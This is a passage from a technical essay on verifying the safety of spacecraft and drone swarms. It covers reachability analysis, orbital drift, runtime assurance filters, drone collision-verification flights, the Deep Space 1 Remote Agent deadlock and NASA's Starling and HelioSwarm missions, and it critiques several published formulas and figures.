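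No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it can reach a given state. Tools instead calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach within a time limit, and usually some that it couldn't. They divide the time into short segments and enclose all the motion during each segment in a simple shape, such as a box. If none of the shapes touches the collision region, no collision can happen within the time limit. If one does, the check is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach the states where the shape and the region overlap.

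*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to a swarm's timing, not its movement. Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes a light and the clock returns to 0. Every other robot that sees the flash multiplies its clock value by a factor α, or resets it to 0 if the result would be 1 or more. The property to prove is that all the robots eventually flash together. With α = 1.3, two robots that start half a cycle apart do so at the ninth flash.

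The first versions of the model handled at most seven robots. Schupp and colleagues then calculated each robot's reachable set separately, linked the sets through a shared time variable, and built only the transitions that could occur. With these changes the tool verified 280 robots in just under four minutes.

That figure applies only when every clock starts at an exactly known value. The swarm then has essentially one possible run, so the check covers little more than a simulation would. When each clock could start anywhere in a range of 1 to 3 per cent of a cycle, the tool verified two robots but ran out of time on three. If a range of clock values straddles the point where the rule changes, the tool has to follow both outcomes, and the number of branches soon becomes unmanageable.

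Checking ranges of starting values matters because the clocks never synchronise from some of them. With α = 1.3, this happens when two clocks start exactly 13/23 of a cycle apart. Whenever one robot flashes, the other's clock jumps from 10/23 to 13/23, so they flash alternately forever. A tiny disturbance would end this alternation, but a check from exact starting values would miss the problem unless someone happened to choose values 13/23 apart.

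### Forces that exist only in software

Designing a swarm to use artificial physics makes its motion easier to analyse. William and Diana Spears introduced the method in 1999, and NASA's FAST team considered it promising but did not include it in their trial. Each craft measures the distance to its neighbours, calculates an imaginary force from each, and fires its thrusters as if those forces were real. In a typical design, two craft repel each other when they are closer than a chosen distance and attract each other when they are farther apart. The craft then tend to settle into a regular lattice, and if one is lost, the others can close the gap.

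The advantage is that engineers can use the ordinary tools of physics, such as conservation of energy. Suppose two one-kilogram craft approach head-on at a relative speed of 1 metre per second, and repel each other with a force of G/r² whenever their distance r is less than 50 metres. Their relative motion has an energy of 0.25 joules. To stop them before they are 15 metres apart, the repulsion has to absorb all of it:

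G × (1/15 − 1/50) ≥ 0.25

This gives G ≥ 5.4. The result covers every head-on approach at that speed or less, and nobody has to search any states.

However, the thrusters must be able to produce the force. The required force at 15 metres is 0.024 newtons, but a 100-square-metre solar sail in the asteroid belt provides about 0.0001 newtons. A sail also can't push a craft towards the Sun. An ANTS craft could therefore calculate the right force and still be unable to produce it.

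The energy argument also weakens as the swarm grows, because conservation of energy allows the energy of the whole swarm to end up in the motion of a single pair. This is extremely unlikely, but a guarantee based on energy alone has to cover it. If 100 one-kilogram craft each move at 0.5 metres per second, the repulsion must be 50 times as strong as in the example. Delays weaken the argument too, because a craft that reacts to where its neighbour was a few seconds ago isn't applying the force that the calculation assumes, and the swarm can gain energy as a result.

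### Why stopping is not safe in orbit

Real forces complicate matters further, because everything in orbit is falling around a larger body. Engineers usually describe the motion of one craft relative to a nearby one with the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations:

x″ = 3ω²x + 2ωy′ + a_x

y″ = −2ωx′ + a_y

z″ = −ω²z + a_z

Here x is the distance outward from the planet, y the distance ahead along the orbit, and z the distance to the side. One prime means velocity and two mean acceleration. The reference craft's orbital rate is ω, in radians per second, and the last term in each line is the acceleration from the thrusters. The equations approximate the motion of craft that are close together and near a circular orbit.

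They have an exact solution, which Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, use to predict where a craft will go if its thrusters fail. Over one full orbit without thrust, the distance along the orbit changes by

Δy = −12πx₀ − 6πy′₀/ω

where x₀ and y′₀ are the starting values.

Suppose a craft is in a circular orbit with a radius 10 metres larger than its neighbour's. Higher orbits are slower, so the craft falls behind at 1.5 × ω × 10. Putting this speed into the formula gives −120π + 90π = −30π, or about 94 metres per orbit, regardless of the planet's size and mass. If a third craft follows 94 metres behind the neighbour in the lower orbit, the higher craft will pass 10 metres above it after one orbit. This counts as a collision under the 15-metre definition used earlier, even though no craft has fired a thruster.

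A drone in this position could stop and hover, but if the spacecraft cancels its velocity relative to its neighbour, it drifts four times as fast. The table uses the 102-minute low Earth orbit that Dunlap and colleagues studied.

| What the craft does, 10 metres above its neighbour | Relative speed at the start | Drift after one orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its own circular orbit | 1.5 cm/s backwards | 94 metres |
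| "Stops" relative to its neighbour | 0 | 377 metres |
| Enters a closed ellipse around its neighbour | 2.1 cm/s backwards | 0 |

The craft that stops also rises to 70 metres above its neighbour halfway through the orbit, then comes back down. A craft can instead do the equivalent of hovering by following the closed ellipse, which takes it around its neighbour once per orbit without using fuel. In this example it would still pass within 10 metres of its neighbour, so an ellipse twice as large would be better.

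The first and third rows differ by only half a centimetre per second. By the same formula, an error of 1 millimetre per second along the orbit causes a drift of about 18 metres per orbit, so even a parked craft has to correct its path occasionally.

A craft is passively safe if it won't collide with anything when its thrusters stop working. Dunlap and colleagues made this one of their safety rules, but checked the unpowered path for only 500 seconds, or 8 per cent of an orbit. In that time the craft in the first row drifts less than 8 metres, so the check would not detect the close pass later in the orbit. They note that only a check with no time limit would guarantee safety for all time.

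Such a rule is harder to write farther from Earth. *Long-Duration Station-Keeping Strategy for Cislunar Spacecraft Formations* (2025) reports that no known formula guarantees passive safety for formations between the Earth and the Moon, where a missed manoeuvre could lead to a collision within days or hours. Its method assumes that a craft's engine will be working again by a certain time. The simple equations would also be unreliable near a small, lumpy asteroid, and a designer would need a model of the asteroid's gravity, which ANTS would have had to measure on arrival.

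### Finding the point of no return

One way to determine how long a safety system can wait before acting is to calculate backwards from a collision. This gives the backward reachable set, which contains every state from which nothing the craft does can guarantee that it avoids a collision.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (Hui, Kam and colleagues, 2026) treats collision avoidance as a game between two satellites in the same orbit. The first tries to stay away from the second, which may manoeuvre however it can, including trying to ram the first. In the paper's example, the first satellite can accelerate at up to 0.1 metres per second squared in each direction and the second at up to 0.05. If the second accelerates towards the first as hard as it can, the first can reduce their closing speed by only 0.05 metres per second each second. Ignoring the small orbital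 terms, the first satellite therefore needs 10 metres to cancel a closing speed of 1 metre per second, and 40 metres to cancel 2 metres per second.

A hybrid automaton then controls the first satellite. The satellite flies normally until it reaches the edge of the backward reachable set, switches to an evasive mode, and returns to its place once it is clear. The four evasive manoeuvres are to climb, descend, brake or accelerate along the orbit.

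The guarantee assumes that the satellite evades in the best possible way, but the proposed evasive mode uses a standard feedback controller with one of four fixed manoeuvres. These manoeuvres need their own reachable sets, which may show that the satellite has to react sooner. The printed formula for the game also swaps the two players, so the first satellite tries to cause the collision and the second tries to prevent it. Because the first has the stronger engine, a program that followed this formula would produce too large a danger zone and trigger needless manoeuvres. Hui and colleagues add that their result applies only to the simplified model, which leaves out sideways motion and the effect of the Earth's bulge.

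The calculation also needs its own grid. With 100 points for each variable, the grid for two satellites moving in a plane has 100 million points, because their relative motion has four variables. In three dimensions there are six variables and a trillion points. A third satellite raises this to 10²⁴. Hui and colleagues suggest handling each nearby pair separately, which keeps the computation manageable, but a satellite that avoids one neighbour could then move into the path of another.

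### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance works like the decision monitors in the previous section, but it checks and corrects commands to the thrusters, many times a minute.

In the simplest version, the safety system predicts the result of the next command and allows it only if a proven backup controller could still keep the craft safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over before the craft crosses a safety limit. Dunlap and colleagues use this method to limit fuel use. When a craft is about to exceed its fuel allowance, the backup controller steers it into a closed ellipse, where it needs no more fuel.

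A gentler version alters the command as little as possible. For each safety rule, engineers write a control barrier function h, which is positive when the craft is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then looks for the thrust closest to the requested one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

for every rule, where α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. (It has nothing to do with the α of the flashing robots.) Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit, it may not fall at all.

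For collisions, h has to include speed. The 12-kilogram craft in the study by Dunlap and colleagues has a thrust of 1 newton in each direction. Even when orbital motion works against it most, the craft can slow down by at least 0.078 metres per second each second. With 10 metres to spare, it can approach a stationary object at up to √(2 × 0.078 × 10), or 1.25 metres per second, and still stop in time.

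When two of these craft approach each other, the rule has a 4 in place of the 2, because it assumes both can brake. They may close at 1.77 metres per second when they are 10 metres apart. If one has a dead engine, the other needs 20 metres to stop and has only 10. Assuming that both can brake is reasonable for a few well-maintained satellites, but it would be a poor choice for ANTS, given its expected losses.

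Dunlap and colleagues tested the filter on five craft inspecting a sixth, with 2,000 simulated runs of 500 seconds each. When one central filter controlled all five, the craft broke no rules in any run. When each craft had its own filter and no information about the others' next moves, 181 runs failed, or about 9 per cent. All the failures came from a rule that a craft's sensor must not face the Sun if it turns towards another craft. To obey it, two craft sometimes had to move in ways that conflicted with their other rules, and neither filter could account for the other craft's conflict. Without this rule, the separate filters also succeeded in every run.

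The central filter is not an option for a swarm spread over a large distance, so the 9 per cent figure is more relevant. Even if 2,000 random runs contain no failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Separate filters can also block each other without a collision. In *Safe Multi-agent Satellite Servicing with Control Barrier Functions*, Parikh, van Wijk and Majji (2025) simulated small satellites moving around on a tumbling object. With one avoidance method, two satellites on symmetrical crossing paths both gave way and got stuck. Parikh and colleagues expect small measurement errors to break the deadlock in practice. In a head-on encounter, one satellite followed the other's route for a while before returning to its own. Neither outcome violates a safety rule, so a swarm that satisfies all of them may still make no progress on its task.

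A safety filter that is too restrictive can prevent a spacecraft from reaching its goal. *SafeSpace* (2026) simulates a satellite with a weak electric engine that has to stay between an inner and an outer boundary. A standard barrier function kept the satellite safe but away from its intended orbit. With several backup controllers, the filter could allow more movement, because only one of them had to be able to bring the satellite back to safety.

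Recent work has moved this technique towards real spacecraft. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) turns the European Space Agency's guidelines for close approaches into filters for a spacecraft with a robotic arm, and tests them in simulation. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) pairs a learned controller with a filter and includes a test on real-time hardware. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* reports that most of its filters needed less than 2 milliseconds per decision on commercial or radiation-tolerant processors suitable for some space missions. A long mission in deep space might need fully radiation-hardened processors, which are often a decade or more behind ordinary ones.

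The same programme found that a learned controller can come to depend on its filter. If training didn't penalise the controller each time the filter intervened, the controller kept entering risky situations that the filter had to correct.

In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite in orbit. The satellite also carried a runtime assurance system, but AFRL (2026) reports that this system ran in "shadow mode", recording how it would have responded. The flight therefore showed that the runtime assurance system runs in space, but not that it can protect a satellite from a bad command.

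### Eight drones outdoors

The most thorough outdoor test of collision verification in a swarm used drones. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley report 140 vehicle flights, including six in which eight drones flew together. They also surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms and found that only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent included one with more than three drones.

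Every half second, each drone goes through the same steps:

1. It estimates its position and velocity, allowing for errors of 1.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second.
2. It calculates a box that should contain all its positions over the next four seconds.
3. It broadcasts the box to the others by radio.
4. It compares each box it receives with its own, discarding any that are more than four seconds old.
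5. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until a person on the ground gives the all-clear.

If the boxes don't overlap, the two drones can't collide until the received box expires. The drones do this without a central computer and don't need to know each other's plans.

With these settings, a drone flying at its top speed of 10 metres per second has a box about 49 metres long and 15 metres wide. Long boxes cause false alarms, because two drones may use the same space at different times. To tighten the box, the program starts with a single four-second step, then repeatedly halves the step length and recalculates until it runs out of time.

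The printed motion model assumes that a drone keeps its current velocity to within 1.5 metres per second. A drone that starts to accelerate sideways at 3 metres per second squared would leave its box after about 1.6 seconds. The next broadcast corrects the box, but the four-second safety guarantee holds only for drones that fly almost straight.

To test the system, the team sent all the drones in a flight to the same point at the same height. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance, and avoided every one. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the method is sound, but soundness in the strict sense requires a proof, and 140 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2 per cent. Drones that flew together also shared wind and radio conditions, so the tests were not fully independent.

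### How many drones the method could handle

The team measured how long each task took and changed the program between two phases of flights. In the first phase, the program started another round of halving whenever any time was left, so it often overran its limit of 5 milliseconds. In the second, it first predicted whether the next round would fit. These are the longest times for any drone, in milliseconds:

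| Task | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate its own box | 16 | 5.3 |
| Encode the message | 0.016 | 0.0076 |
| Deliver the message by radio | 970 | 2,772 |
| Decode one received message | 0.13 | 0.072 |
| Compare one pair of boxes | 0.012 | 0.71 |

From these times, one can derive how large a swarm the onboard computer could handle. In each period T, a drone calculates and encodes one box, then decodes and compares one box from each of the other N − 1 drones. All of this must fit into the period:

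T ≥ t_box + t_encode + (N − 1)(t_decode + t_compare)

Solving for N gives

N ≤ (T − t_box − t_encode) / (t_decode + t_compare) + 1

Phillips and colleagues report a limit of 3,968 drones from the worst times of the first phase, but the printed times give a limit of 3,409. With T at 500 milliseconds, the fraction's numerator is 483.984 and its denominator is 0.142. A decoding time of 0.11 milliseconds would give exactly 3,968, but the largest value in the table is 0.13.

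The second phase makes a much bigger difference. Comparing two boxes took up to 0.71 milliseconds, about 60 times as long as before, and the study doesn't explain why. By this measure, the improved program could handle at most 633 drones, less than a fifth of the earlier limit, though it was better at keeping to its time limit.

Both numbers are far above what the radio could support. With eight drones, the calculations took at most about 17 milliseconds of each half second. But the drones received only about 60 per cent of the messages they should have, even though together they sent just 16 per second. Messages took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds to arrive on average, and almost 2.8 seconds in the worst case. A swarm of 633 would send 1,266 messages per second over the same shared network. Phillips and colleagues suggest giving each drone its own time slot so that messages don't interfere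 with one another, but with 633 drones each slot would last less than a millisecond.

The long-range link in the ANTS proposal is even slower, at ten bits per second. A box for position and velocity consists of 12 numbers, which take 38 seconds to send at 32 bits each. A box valid for four seconds would therefore expire long before it arrived. A dozen craft sharing one channel around an asteroid would need almost eight minutes to send one message each.

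### When a message doesn't arrive

The system compares two drones' boxes only when a message arrives. If a message is missing, the guarantee no longer holds for that pair, but no alarm sounds, so in practice the system treats the drones as if they were safely apart. Phillips and colleagues do acknowledge that a drone should regard its safety as uncertain if it receives a box too late.

Their solution is to send enough messages. If each one has a 40 per cent chance of getting lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent. All five must come early enough to be useful. If a box covers four seconds and delivery takes half a second, 3.5 seconds remain for the four intervals between the five messages. The drones must therefore broadcast at least every 0.875 seconds:

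T ≤ (4 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

The published formula has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it gives a broadcast interval of 1.125 seconds. At that interval, only four messages would fit in the available time, and the chance that at least one arrives would drop to 97 per cent. The error did no harm in the experiments because the drones broadcast every half second, which leaves time for eight messages and raises the chance to 99.9 per cent.

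This figure is still too optimistic. If a drone needs two seconds to brake, only the first four messages arrive in time to help, which brings the chance back to 97 per cent. With the longest delivery time of the second phase, only three messages arrive in time even without allowing for braking, and the chance is 94 per cent. The calculation also treats each loss as independent, but radio losses often come in runs. When one drone's body blocks another's antenna, for example, the fifth message is likely to fail for the same reason as the first four.

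A stricter rule would make a drone brake when a neighbour's messages go missing. Braking after every missing message would be useless, since each drone has seven neighbours and would miss at least one message in 97 per cent of periods. If a drone braked only after missing eight messages in a row from the same neighbour, it would stop needlessly about once every three minutes. This would restore the guarantee for drones that fly straight, and a mission might accept the needless stops.

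Spacecraft can't use this rule unchanged because they have no safe way to stop, but they often have much more time. The craft that drifts towards its neighbour at 1.5 centimetres per second takes about an hour and a half to cover most of the 94 metres. If it broadcasts every ten minutes and 40 per cent of its messages get lost independently, the chance that at least one of nine arrives is 99.97 per cent. A solar storm could silence the radios for longer than that. Spacecraft would then depend on already being in closed ellipses that keep them apart.

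## What verification real space missions have had

The clearest evidence that model checking can find faults that matter in space comes from a single craft, Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology. In May 1999, NASA let a program called the Remote Agent control the probe. Operators gave the program goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, instead of a timed list of commands. Its planner worked out how to meet the goals, its executive carried out the plan, and its diagnosis program looked for faults.

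A group at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the executive in 1997, during its development. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they turned about 3,000 lines of the program into a 500-line model for SPIN, a widely used model checker. The executive runs many tasks at once, and these can conflict, for example when one task turns a camera on and another turns it off. Each task therefore reserves the conditions it needs in a shared table. A background task called the daemon compares this table with the state of the spacecraft. The group checked two properties:

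- A task releases all its reservations before it ends.
- If a reserved condition stops holding, every task that relies on it eventually stops: G (broken → F stopped).

SPIN found five errors. Four violated these properties, and the other only made the program do some work twice. A search typically covered 3,000 to 200,000 states and took 20 seconds or less, but building the model by hand took about 12 person-weeks. The developers agreed that they would probably not have found the errors otherwise.

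### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

One of the five errors could occur just after the daemon had finished a check:

1. The daemon reads a counter of events and finds nothing new.
2. A condition fails, and a wake-up signal goes out.
3. The daemon was still awake when the signal came, so the signal has no effect, and the daemon now goes to sleep.

The failed condition then goes unnoticed. Havelund and colleagues proposed putting the check and the sleep command in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt.

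The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, engineers noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, reports that the executive had stopped responding to its plan, although the spacecraft was healthy. Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for the other to wake it, because one had missed a signal in the way described above.

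Ground testing had not revealed this deadlock. The engineers had run more than 300 tests on a fast, simplified testbed for each of six software releases, but only two on the most realistic testbed. The two tasks had run through the same sequence thousands of times without a failure, but their exact timing depends on what else the computer is doing, and that was different in flight.

The engineers found the cause within a day and wrote a correction. Mission managers decided not to install it, because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock was unlikely to happen again soon. The Remote Agent met its remaining objectives in a six-hour run on 21 May.

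Havelund and colleagues then tested whether their tools could have caught the error. They knew only that it involved an exchange between the planner and the executive. Part of the group read the code on a Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The rest built a small model of those lines in Java, and by Sunday morning their tool, Java PathFinder, had found the deadlock. The finding was only partly due to the tool, since members of the group had recognised the pattern from 1997, but the tool showed that the suspicious code could deadlock.

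The 1997 check missed this deadlock because the faulty code was not in the model. Programmers wrote that code after the check had ended, in another part of the executive. They repeated a mistake that SPIN had already found. Havelund and colleagues had set out to evaluate model checking. Covering the whole program was not their task, and they lacked the resources for it. To protect a mission, a team would have to repeat the check whenever the code changes, which is impractical if each model takes 12 person-weeks. This was one of the group's reasons for developing Java PathFinder, which translates Java programs into models automatically.

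In another fault during the run on 21 May, a message about the engine disappeared before it reached the Remote Agent, so the program's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, and the engineers never found out why the message was lost. They had known that the program was vulnerable to lost messages, but had decided that a fix was beyond the experiment's scope. A proof that assumed reliable messages would not have covered this fault. The drone study in the previous section had the same gap, because a lost message raised no alarm there.

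### How later autonomous software was checked

Few later missions made as much use of formal methods. In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022) surveys autonomous software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and finds that most of the verification effort went into testing and human review.

| Software | Formal methods | Tests and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Sciencecraft on the satellite Earth Observing One, 2004–2017 | Static analysis; some automatically generated checks during flight | Tests at several levels; a review of more than 80 ways to harm the craft |
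| AEGIS, which chooses targets for instruments on Mars rovers | Static analysis | Tests on workstations and ground rovers; code reviews |
| Flight software of the Mars rover Curiosity | SPIN on critical code with many concurrent tasks; code generated from specifications; static analysis | Extensive tests; code and design reviews |
| IPEX, a small satellite that processed images on board | Static analysis | Tests of normal, abnormal and extreme cases; reviews |
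| Activity scheduler for the Mars rover Perseverance | Static analysis | Tests that included about a year of data from the rover's operations |

A static analyser scans a program for certain kinds of mistake without running it. Chien counts static analysis as a formal method, but in general it can't show that a scheduler makes good decisions. The use of SPIN on Curiosity was more like the earlier work on the Remote Agent, and Chien notes that world-class experts carried it out.

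The shortage of experts is one of four obstacles that Chien describes. Earlier sections discussed two of the others, mistakes in specifications and searches that take too much computation. The fourth is that spacecraft software has to handle geometry, continuous quantities and several time scales together, which is difficult to express in most formal notations.

Testing has limits too. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines of the space shuttle's avionics software, which engineers checked unusually thoroughly. At that rate, the 56,000 lines of the Perseverance scheduler would contain five or six defects. Chien therefore remains optimistic about formal methods, even though the survey found little use of them.

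A mission may not have to meet the strictest standards. Havelund and colleagues state that the Remote Agent was exempt from the testing standards for flight software because it was an experiment. The mission relied instead on a safeguard that let a single command, from the ground or from the craft's own fault protection, disable the program completely.

### Starling and the choice of what to observe

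NASA's Starling is a swarm of four CubeSats that went into orbit in July 2023, at an altitude of about 575 kilometres. NASA classified the mission as a research and technology project under its procedure NPR 7120.8. One of its experiments was Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA), software that lets the craft divide up observations without a leader or instructions from the ground.

The craft used signals from GPS satellites to study the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. Charged particles delay these signals, so a receiver can estimate how many electrons lie along the path. Adams and Frank (2024), in *The Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA)*, explain that each craft can usually receive signals from 10 to 20 GPS satellites. The team limited this number, for example to four, so that the software had to choose among the satellites.

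Cramer, Cellucci and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Testing of Autonomous Distributed Space Systems*, define the best choice as the one that maximises

α Σ (βE + (1 − β)X) + (1 − α) r C

The sum covers every signal the swarm chooses to measure. For each signal, E is a reward for exploring and X is a reward for observing something interesting, such as a high electron count. C is the number of different GPS satellites the swarm covers, and r is a constant. The designers set α and β to control how much each aim counts.

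For example, suppose r is 1 and two craft can each follow one of two GPS satellites. Following satellite 1 earns either craft a reward of 0.9, and following satellite 2 earns 0.3. If α is 0.5, following different satellites scores 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6, while both following satellite 1 scores 1.4. If α is 0.8, both following satellite 1 is better, by 1.64 to 1.36. So if the designers chose the wrong α, software that maximises the formula perfectly may still make a choice that scientists dislike.

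Once a second, each craft shares its measurements and calculates a plan for the whole swarm. If all the craft have the same information and the same rule for breaking ties, they arrive at the same plan. If a message is late, their plans may differ, and two craft might measure the same signal while another goes unmeasured. Cramer and colleagues accepted this and didn't require the craft to agree before acting. The same design would be dangerous for deciding which of two craft should move out of the way.

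### What Starling's flight showed

Before sending commands to the craft, the Starling team ran them on a ground simulator that included real hardware. *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the craft sent down all their GPS data, whether or not DSA had selected it, so that the team could later work out the best selection and compare it with DSA's. A bad selection therefore lost no data, which made it reasonable to rely on tests.

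The main flight result is how often the craft had the same plan. In one period, all three participating craft agreed in 893 of the 2,709 seconds counted, or 33 per cent. The longest disagreement lasted 46 seconds, far below the team's target of five minutes. In temporal logic with one-second steps, the target would be G (F≤300 agree), and it held throughout the counted seconds. But the period lasted 96 minutes, so the count omits more than half of it, perhaps because of gaps in the data.

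Miller and colleagues give a mean time of 2.04 seconds until the craft agreed again, which seems to understate how long disagreements lasted. The mean equals the 1,816 seconds of disagreement divided by the 892 intervals between one second of agreement and the next, so it appears to include intervals of zero length, when agreement continued. If agreement usually lasted three seconds at a time, the average disagreement lasted about six seconds, which is still well within the target.

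NASA describes the swarm as spreading this work across four spacecraft, but Miller and colleagues report that only three took part. A radio problem kept Starling-1 from receiving the DSA software from the ground. The other craft could have passed the software on, but the link between spacecraft was unreliable for files larger than 50 kilobytes. Starling-1 also had a propellant leak, which lowered its orbit and left it more than 3,000 kilometres from the others for a time.

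Benz, in *Starling CubeSat Swarm*, rates the DSA experiment as a minimum success because it missed its target for reducing the number of commands from the ground. The evidence for DSA comes from tests and flight data, and neither Benz nor Miller and colleagues mention a formal proof. The DSA team did look into formal methods, and Adams and Frank list its 2022 paper on using runtime verification to help a swarm recognise its own state. It is unclear from the flight results whether any such monitor ran on Starling.

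### Manoeuvres that the craft planned but never made

Another Starling experiment was meant to let the craft maintain their own formation. A mistake here could have wasted fuel or caused a collision, so the team was much more cautious. A plan could change a craft's speed by at most 0.6 metres per second in total, and by at most 0.292 metres per second in any one manoeuvre. Ground staff also had to check each plan for possible collisions and approve it.

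The first plan, on 1 February 2024, called for a total of 4.56 metres per second, more than seven times the limit. Later plans called for about 1.20, still over the limit. The team then discovered that the navigation software made an error when it converted positions from coordinates that turn with the Earth to coordinates that don't. When the craft used positions directly from the GPS receiver instead, the plans met the limits. But in a rehearsal, in which the software couldn't command the spacecraft, the team found that the software sent its commands at the wrong time.

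As a result, the craft didn't carry out any of their own plans during the main mission. Ground operators commanded every formation manoeuvre, including those in March 2024 that put the craft into the kind of passively safe ellipses described in the previous section.

The limits worked much like a runtime monitor, stopping bad plans before anybody knew what was wrong with the navigation software. A proof of the planner alone could have missed both errors, because it would probably have relied on the assumptions that the planner received correct positions and that its commands were executed promptly.

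Signal delay would not prevent the same procedure from working in the asteroid belt. The procedure allowed a day between planning and moving, and a signal to ANTS and back would take less than an hour. The difficulty would be having people review plans for 1,000 craft.

### Larger swarms on the ground and new tests in orbit

To see how DSA would work with more craft, NASA installed 100 spacecraft computers in racks at Ames and simulated a swarm around the Moon that would provide a navigation service similar to GPS. NASA reports nearly 100 tests in the two years to September 2024, with swarms of different sizes and at different altitudes. It planned a round with even larger swarms from 2026. In *Investigating Low-Altitude Constellations of Ad-Hoc Lunar PNT System for Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy*, Kim, Kempa and colleagues simulated 100 craft at an altitude of 100 kilometres, while earlier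 studies had used 21 craft at 5,500 kilometres.

In these simulations, two craft can improve their position estimates by pointing their antennas at each other, but a craft with one antenna can have only one partner at a time, so the software has to choose the pairs. It estimates how much uncertainty each possible pair would have left and looks for the set of pairs with the smallest total. There are about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways to divide 100 craft into pairs. A good algorithm can find the best one without trying them all, but 100 tests can sample only a tiny share of the situations that the algorithm might face.

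NASA also extended the flight mission as Starling 1.5+. According to NASA, in the summer of 2025 DSA was allowed to switch on the craft's radios by itself. When a craft detected a sudden rise in electron density, DSA switched on its radio to share the data, and the swarm then planned observations together. The craft could also exchange large files by breaking them into small pieces, which addressed the limitation that had kept Starling-1 out of the earlier experiment.

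If a craft switches on its radio to report something while the other radios are off, no other craft will hear it. NASA's account leaves out how the other radios came to be on at the right time. A model checker could use a small model with four craft to test whether every report eventually reaches the rest of the swarm.

The extension also combined two navigation programs. StarFOX tracks other objects with the craft's star cameras, and autoNGC plans manoeuvres. NASA says the swarm can use them to plan ways around objects. It doesn't report that any craft carried out such a manoeuvre on its own, or how the team checked the plans.

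In August 2026, NASA announced another successful test on Starling, of a system called FALCON that navigates optically, without GPS (donmcgee, 2026, *NASA Demonstrates GPS-Free Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation System on Starling Swarm*). Such a system would be necessary in the asteroid belt, where there is no GPS. The successful flight is good evidence that FALCON works in low Earth orbit, but the lighting and the visible objects would be different near an asteroid.

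### Planning for faults in HelioSwarm

HelioSwarm, a NASA mission in development, will study turbulence in the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. It will consist of a hub and eight smaller craft, tens to thousands of kilometres apart. Miller and colleagues give 2029 as the mission's planned date. In August 2026, NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* described how the company Qualtech Systems analysed possible faults in an early version of the design.

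The company first described the mission's requirements and main subsystems in SysML v2, a standard language for engineering models. Its software then translated this description into a model of what can fail and how each failure spreads. From that model, the software generated two standard analyses. The failure modes and effects analysis lists what happens if each component fails. The fault tree analysis works back from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

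As an invented example, suppose a craft loses contact with Earth if its radio fails or if both of its computers fail. If the radio has a 1 per cent chance of failing and each computer a 5 per cent chance, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing contact is

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.05²) = 0.0125

or 1.25 per cent. Most of this risk comes from the radio, so a third computer would hardly help. The analysis of HelioSwarm gave practical advice of a similar kind, such as where to put sensors so that the craft can detect faults.

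Generating the analyses from the design model is an improvement because engineers can repeat them when the design changes. Specialists have often added fault management only after the main design was finished, using separate models that could conflict with the design.

This is systematic reasoning about a model, but it isn't formal verification of the swarm's behaviour. A standard fault tree represents whether components work or fail, but not the order in which messages arrive, so it would not have revealed the deadlock on Deep Space 1, where every component was working. The NASA article describes neither model checking nor tests of HelioSwarm's flight software, so it provides no evidence about how well the software will coordinate nine craft.

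### A proof about links between satellites

In *Formal Verification of a Generic Algorithm for TDM Communication*, Popovic, Popovic and colleagues (2025) used formal verification on software for groups of satellites. The software lets satellites exchange data in time slots, for example to work out their orbits together. In each slot, a satellite sends its data to every partner on its list for that slot, waits for a message from each, and then moves on to the next slot. If a faster satellite sends a message for a later slot, the receiver stores it until then.

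The team translated the Python program by hand into CSP, one of the notations from NASA's ANTS trial. A model checker called PAT then confirmed three properties:

- The satellites never reach a deadlock.
- At least one run reaches the end of the last time slot.
- Every run eventually reaches the end of the last time slot.

The third property makes the second redundant, but the second is a useful first check while a model is still under construction.

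These results hold when every satellite exchanges data with every other. Popovic and colleagues chose this arrangement because it involves the most messages, and they acknowledge that they checked no other. In the intended application, the satellites typically form a bus or a ring. Those arrangements need their own checks, because an arrangement with more messages isn't necessarily harder in every respect. The results also cover only the number of satellites in the model, which the paper doesn't give.

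The model also assumes that every message arrives. In a group of four satellites, 12 messages travel in each slot. If each had a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, at least one would be lost in about 11 per cent of slots. The receiver in the model has no time limit, so it would wait forever for a lost message unless another part of the system resent it.

The model may also contain a mistake. According to the text, a satellite with nothing to send skips the slot. In the printed CSP, it moves to the next slot but then still sends and receives, because the "otherwise" is missing. This would not have affected the result if every satellite in the check had data to send.

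### Comparing the model with the machine

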